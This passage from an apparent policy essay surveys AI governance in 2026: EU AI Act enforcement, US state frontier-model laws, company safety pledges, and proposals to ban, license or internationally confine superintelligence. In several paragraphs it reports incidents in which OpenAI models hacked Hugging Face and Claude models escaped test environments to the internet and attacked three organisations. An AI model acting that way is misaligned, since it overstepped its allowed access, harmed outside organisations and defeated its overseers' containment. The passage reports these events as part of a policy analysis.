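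The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

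The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

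A harder case came from events the drafters had not planned for. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these requests as the first test of the rules.

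Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these attacks, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and research is exempt. A Commission official accepted that the Act does not cover testing but argued that it applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

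The Commission's reading has some support in its own guidance, which tells developers of the riskiest models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a company could reasonably object that an escaped experiment is not a product. The drafters expected danger to come from models that companies sold. If the EU's courts decide that the Act doesn't cover the attacks, the drafters will have regulated the right companies but made those companies' duties begin too late.

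On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Sorting AI systems by use suits this case because the harm is the same whichever model produces the image. But the ban was not a rule made in advance, because such apps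 were already in use.

### Lists, tests and disclosure

Lawmakers can keep a law current by putting its details in a list that a regulator can update. The AI Act does this with its high-risk uses and its compute threshold. The Commission can amend either by a *delegated act*, which becomes law unless Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This is far quicker than passing a new law. But officials still have to decide to use the power, and companies that would lose from a change have reason to argue for waiting. Officials may have left the threshold unchanged because they think it is still useful, or because they are reluctant to start that argument.

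Another option is to regulate models by what they can do in tests. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon measures that danger more directly than counting operations does. But good tests are expensive, and a regulator can run them only after training, when a thief could already steal the model. Tests can also miss abilities that appear later, when users combine the model with other tools.

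*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter, then evaluating the models that pass it more closely. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs €1 million. Testing them all would cost €200 million. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing costs €40 million and misses one dangerous model. As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below the threshold unless the regulator lowers it, which means paying for more tests.

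Lawmakers can also require developers to disclose their own safety rules and follow them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. California's, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours.

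A disclosure rule stays useful longer than a detailed rule because each company can revise its plan as its models change, without waiting for legislators. But the company also decides what the plan requires. A Californian developer can weaken its plan, though it has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The state can punish a company more easily for breaking its plan than for writing a weak one.

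Audits are meant to deal with part of this problem by having an outsider check whether the company has done what it claims. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later dropped the audits but still depends on a compute threshold. Auditors would also need to know what counts as a safe model, and the EU's late standards show how long such questions can take to settle.

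### Promises that companies made to themselves

Before most of these laws existed, several developers published *if-then commitments*, in which they promised to take certain precautions or stop if one of their models reached a certain level of danger. These commitments suit a technology nobody can predict, because the company doesn't have to guess when the danger will arise.

The value of such a promise depends on how much it changes what the company does, which Downs and his co-authors call "depth" when they assess treaties. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that included letting outsiders test their systems. Deccan Herald notes that most of the companies were already doing this, so by that standard the promise had almost no depth.

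Anthropic went further in September 2023, adopting a policy that committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards, as the policy required.

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, a change made to avoid slowing development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual difficulty with one-sided restraint is that a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful, and no rival had promised to stop if Anthropic did. Pausing would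 also have meant giving up more as Anthropic's business grew. Anthropic can fairly argue that stopping alone would not have made the world much safer, but that was also true when it made the pledge in 2023.

OpenAI's promise faced a more direct test. Its safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version committed OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Within a week it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and began the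 restricted release.

OpenAI applied its most serious warning to its own flagship product and lost several weeks of work. It's hard to know how much of that delay the promise caused, because the Hugging Face attack had become known in July and would have forced some response anyway. OpenAI also decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. In these few cases, the companies kept their promises to add precautions, and OpenAI paused briefly, but Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise to stop before ever using it.

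### Objections to writing the rules early

The simplest objection is cost. The Commission acknowledged that the high-risk duties would have been expensive to follow without standards. For general-purpose models, the burden depends on the developer's size. If compliance costs €1 million and training costs €50 million, the rules add 2 per cent. But Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year. If that continues and training costs fall in proportion, the same training run will cost about €10 million after four years, and the rules will add 10 per cent.

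The EU has tried to limit this burden. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its changes. Developers of free, open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk.

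Critics also argue that early rules aim at the wrong things. During the final negotiations, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels warned that the text might end up "prehistorical". The 2021 list of uses did miss the most important development of the next two years. But if the EU had waited until ChatGPT appeared, it would still have had to guess how AI would develop. It would also have had to regulate companies with hundreds of millions of users and much larger lobbying budgets, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission already faces this kind of pressure from President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

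A third worry is that rules protect the companies that are already ahead, because large firms can afford lawyers and safety teams and new ones can't. The lobbying in Brussels gives some reason to doubt this. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that large technology companies had privileged access to officials and used it to fight requirements for the models underlying products like ChatGPT. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a stake in this finding. But companies would have little reason to fight rules they expected to shield them from competition, though they may still learn to benefit from rules they opposed.

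The threshold was supposed to protect newcomers by exempting small developers, but it has only partly done so. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the French start-up whose interests France was defending in 2023, had trained two models above 10^25 operations by the summer of 2024. If the Commission leaves the number where it is, each year more small developers will take on duties that legislators designed for the richest companies of 2023. Raising the number would spare them but would also exempt older models that are as dangerous as before.

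## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence or confine it to a few

The EU's AI Act lets a company train a model of any size if it follows the rules. In September 2026 two American legislators proposed banning anyone from building superintelligence. Other proposals would reserve the most advanced AI for a few governments, or for one project that many governments share.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September in a press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and begun to review models. The department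 would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, have described what it would ban in two ways. An early summary included any system that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The later press release refers to AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains". Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. A court could plausibly find that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and so fall under the earlier wording. Even the narrower wording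 doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. A developer also can't test a model before training it, so the developer might learn only afterwards that it had committed a crime.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic is preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress that month. A Democratic majority could give the bill a hearing, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it. Casar is still promoting the bill. On 30 November he responded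 to new proposals from Anthropic's chief executive by writing that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Campaigns for a treaty

An American ban would not bind other countries, so the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

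Campaigners had already been asking for such agreements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Unlike the bill, the statement would allow the ban to end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI.

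In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. That same week, Trump opposed governing it internationally. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* with measures that a country could adopt alone. He wants governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Companies that fail basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market. This resembles the trade restrictions in the treaty on CFCs and would give some influence to countries without their own AI developers.

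One of the most detailed treaty texts comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Its draft, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. People could keep using existing AI applications, but members would forbid research that made superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. The team acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

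### What inspectors could count

Monitoring could begin at the chip factories, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A register could record each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors could compare the register with what they found in data centres. Between visits, a trusted computer could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip registered in Singapore replies to a computer there within four thousandths of a second, it is at most 600 km away and can't be in Beijing.

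Large data centres are also hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling equipment use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling plant and power lines.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In traditional training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data for weeks, whereas answering customers takes only small groups of chips that work separately. Inspectors could measure this traffic to detect training, or limit the connections between groups to hinder it. But developers now do part of their training by having a model produce many answers and learn from the best ones, which looks much more like answering customers.

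The table below shows what a hidden cluster could do, which helps explain why MIRI's limit is only 16 chips. It assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed and compares them with the Institute for Progress's estimate that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. The last column uses a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the largest that Epoch AI has identified.

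| Hidden chips | Share of China's estimated total | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 per cent | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 0.06 per cent | 29 days | 40 years |
| 17,000 | 1 per cent | Under 2 days | 2 years and 4 months |
| 100,000 | 6 per cent | 7 hours | 5 months |

Inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of the chips could therefore still miss enough chips to break the treaty's limit in two days. They would be much more likely to notice a project the size of today's largest training runs, but better training methods would make such a project easier to hide. If those methods halved the necessary computation every year, after five years 17,000 chips could do in about a month what now takes them more than two years.

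The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips, and the research restrictions are its weakest point, because a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new training method. Governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but they couldn't count research the way they can count chips. Inspectors also couldn't recall models that anyone can already download, and a secret project could use those models to help with its research.

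Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. This problem would be severe in data centres that serve banks, hospitals and armies at the same time. Sealed devices could limit what inspectors learn by reporting only the number and type of operations, but each government would then have to trust equipment that the other might have tampered with.

### Would governments keep a ban?

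Armies gave up poison gas partly because it rarely won battles. A ban on superintelligence would probably be harder to achieve, because a superintelligence that did what its builders wanted might be the most valuable technology anyone had ever owned. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

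Supporters of a ban reply that nobody could own a superintelligence because nobody could control it. If they are right, superintelligence is more like a mirror bacterium than a nuclear weapon, because it would threaten its makers along with everyone else. Scientists agreed about mirror life within a couple of years because hardly anyone stood to gain from it. Governments and companies, however, disagree about which comparison fits superintelligence.

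An invented example shows how much depends on that. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and expects to lose 1,000 if the system escapes control. If nobody else can build one, the project is worthwhile as long as the government puts the risk of escape below about 9 per cent. At 5 per cent it expects to gain 45, and at 20 per cent it expects to lose 120. Now suppose that a rival will build one anyway, with the same risk of escape, and that the government loses 50 if it comes second to a rival that keeps control. At a risk of 20 per cent, the government expects to lose 120 if it builds first and 240 if it holds back, so it builds despite the expected loss.

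Fear of superintelligence alone is not enough, then. Each government also has to believe that the other has stopped.

Reciprocity is a weaker restraint on superintelligence than it was on gas. Britain could have answered a German gas attack within days, but a state whose rival had secretly built a controllable superintelligence might be unable to respond. Other states therefore have to detect a secret programme before it succeeds, and they may not. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, such a programme had a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If that chance rises above 22 per cent, no deal holds even when outsiders catch every unfinished programme, because a cheat is too likely to succeed before it is caught.

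A country that stops enriching uranium at 60 per cent is nearly ready to make a bomb, and developers that stop just short of superintelligence would be in a similar position. This is a good argument for setting the limit well below the dangerous level. A low limit leaves more time to detect cheating and respond, but it also forbids many harmless models.

The small number of states that would need to agree at first is more encouraging. Klyman and Piliero (2024) estimate in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. An agreement between those two and the few other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could cover most of what a developer needs. But it would have to include more countries as chips became cheaper.

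A compute limit is much clearer than the word "superintelligence", but it marks a difference of degree, and Schelling thought rivals would struggle to maintain limits of that kind. Nothing special happens at 10^24 operations, so a government that wanted more could always propose a slightly higher number. A ban on recursive self-improvement looks more like a difference in kind, but the line blurs if a laboratory keeps one engineer to approve whatever the AI suggests.

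### A club for advanced AI

Emery-Xu and his co-authors call the closest equivalent to the nuclear system "NPT+". Under this non-proliferation system, the leading states would keep advanced AI, prevent it from spreading and agree not to use it in certain ways. They consider it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, but warn that it may work less well for AI.

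The great powers would find a club easier to accept than a ban because they would give up little. They could use the same chip registers and concentrate their monitoring on outsiders. Members would also have some reason to follow the rules on use, since a member that broke them could expect others to break them too.

The club would have trouble keeping finished models inside. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a published model. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of the line between running a power station and making bomb material, because a system that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, the club would have to stop its members' companies from publishing their models' weights. China's leading developers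 have built much of their reputation on publishing theirs.

Klyman and Piliero would rather let the technology spread and limit what states do with it. Their model is the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require states to give notice of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Such rules could help with hacking or propaganda, where a government decides what to do, but would help much less if the danger came from a system that no government was directing.

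NPT+ has the same gap. It addresses the danger that AI will spread to the wrong people, but members could keep racing one another towards superintelligence. If the technology is dangerous even to its makers, the club might only reduce the number of places where an accident could happen.

A club would also need to offer outsiders something. Under Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict access to chips and other essential inputs for countries that stay out. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries feel that the nuclear powers never kept their side of that bargain, so the club would be more attractive if its members could show that they were sharing the benefits.

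### One developer for everyone

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also revive the idea behind the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy. In their version, which they call an International Monopoly, a single organisation would build advanced AI on behalf of its member states. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed a version of this in 2023, in which one highly secure international laboratory would develop advanced AI while governments prohibited similar work everywhere else. Many plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would add a public laboratory without restricting the other developers.

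A true monopoly would be easier to monitor than a set of rules about what each country may do. Any large training run outside the organisation would be a violation, just as any national uranium plant would have been under the 1946 plan. But states would have to give up control over the technology.

They would also have to decide who ran the organisation. The 1946 plan's solution, spreading the plants among countries, does not work well for model weights, because any country with a copy could leave the organisation and keep the whole technology. Keeping the only copy in one country would let that country seize it.

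The paper concludes that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible. A monopoly was not feasible in 1946, even though the United States then had a bigger lead over its rivals in nuclear weapons than it now has in AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal that needs the least agreement comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. Knowing this, neither side would make an all-out attempt to build one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position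 of the leading AI powers.

Sabotage could begin with spies and hackers quietly spoiling a training run. If that failed, a state could attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. The three authors suggest building data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die. They would combine deterrence with a club by keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile smaller states.

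Deterrence would work without a treaty or trust, and the size of data centres helps because a rival knows where to strike. But both sides need to recognise what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas nobody has agreed on what an all-out attempt at superintelligence looks like from outside. A government might attack too late, or bomb a data centre over a model that turned out to be ordinary.

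Each side would also have a reason to bury or scatter its data centres. An attack could then leave outsiders knowing less than before, as the bombing of Iran did. Model weights are far easier to move than uranium, and a laboratory with a spare copy would lose mainly time and chips.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found in academic databases and on the web, that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety rules.

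Her main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI. The comparison gives them a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious plans respectable enough to discuss.

This argument supports studying nuclear history, but a government couldn't use it to choose between the proposals. Hatz included only works that were explicit attempts to draw lessons from a nuclear case or theory, so people who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to appear in her sample. Nuclear deterrence can also lead to opposite conclusions in the works she describes. MAIM requires rivals' data centres to remain vulnerable, because attacking them is the penalty for cheating. Seth Baum and his colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI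 powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, which would make the same attack an offence.

Two of the lessons she collects apply directly to a restricted club. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be. Jeffrey Ding studied American help with nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side had to reveal sensitive information.

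### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On 30 November 2026 the two leading American developers published their own ideas within hours of each other. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company wants to go on building smarter AI, so its proposal is closer to a rising limit on capability than to a ban or a restricted club.

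InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence. AI companies would adopt common standards and raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand, and that society should decide how far ahead of people AI may go. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

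OpenAI would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. Their geometric mean is 1/4, because 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 is also 1/64. Perplexity is one divided by that mean, so here it is 4.

Perplexity usually improves smoothly as models grow, so a regulator could see a threshold coming. But models read text in pieces, and laboratories divide it differently. If another model splits the same three words into six pieces and gives the whole phrase the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the phrase no better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step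 reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

Anthropic's chief executive would rather limit the pace of AI development than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law for frontier developers based on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress.

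Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the last two. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. It would also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these to caps on computing power, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

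Anthropic has started with a wait of 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that recursive self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six waits of 90 days at most about a year and a half. The delay could be shorter because the company could keep using its previous model in the meantime.

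The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls this substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which METR's researchers attributed largely to help from AI. That finding makes a limit on self-improvement look more urgent and a two-week wait look less adequate.

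Both companies would remain free to build superintelligence eventually. They have an obvious interest in keeping that freedom, but that doesn't make their objections to a ban wrong.

### The case against a ban, and the replies

Opponents object to the vague definition, and also argue that a ban would help rivals who ignored it. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If American developers stopped for 18 months and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, China would end up six to twelve months ahead. China might slow down without American models to learn from, but an American government is unlikely to rely on that.

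This is a strong objection to the Sanders bill, which would start its pause immediately whatever China did, but a weaker one to a treaty that binds both countries. Supporters also reply that if superintelligence would escape its makers' control, the first country to build it would gain nothing.

Another objection is that a ban would lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, came to AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. Aguirre answers that people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases without building superintelligence. He may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows how many cures would require superintelligence. The harm from a mistaken ban also depends on whether it can be reversed, so a prohibition that ends when scientists agree on a safe method risks less than the bill's permanent one, which Congress would have to repeal.

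Opponents also worry about concentrated power. OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives people choices and keeps power dispersed. A government with the power to inspect every large data centre and approve every advanced model could favour its friends. Supporters reply that the winner of an unrestricted race would hold far more power, with nobody to inspect it. This reply is stronger for a ban than for a club or a joint developer, because a ban gives officials the power to block development, while the other two would also give a small group control of the technology itself.

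### What governments and companies have agreed

The United States and China have taken a small step towards cooperation on AI. After President Xi's visit in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

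On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei writes that the accord encouraged other companies to accept outside evaluators, and that evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic.

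Neither arrangement forbids anyone to build anything. Amodei welcomes the hotline with China and wants wider cooperation on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports. That is a reasonable position for an American company, though a Chinese official could fairly describe it as asking China to cooperate while staying behind the United States.
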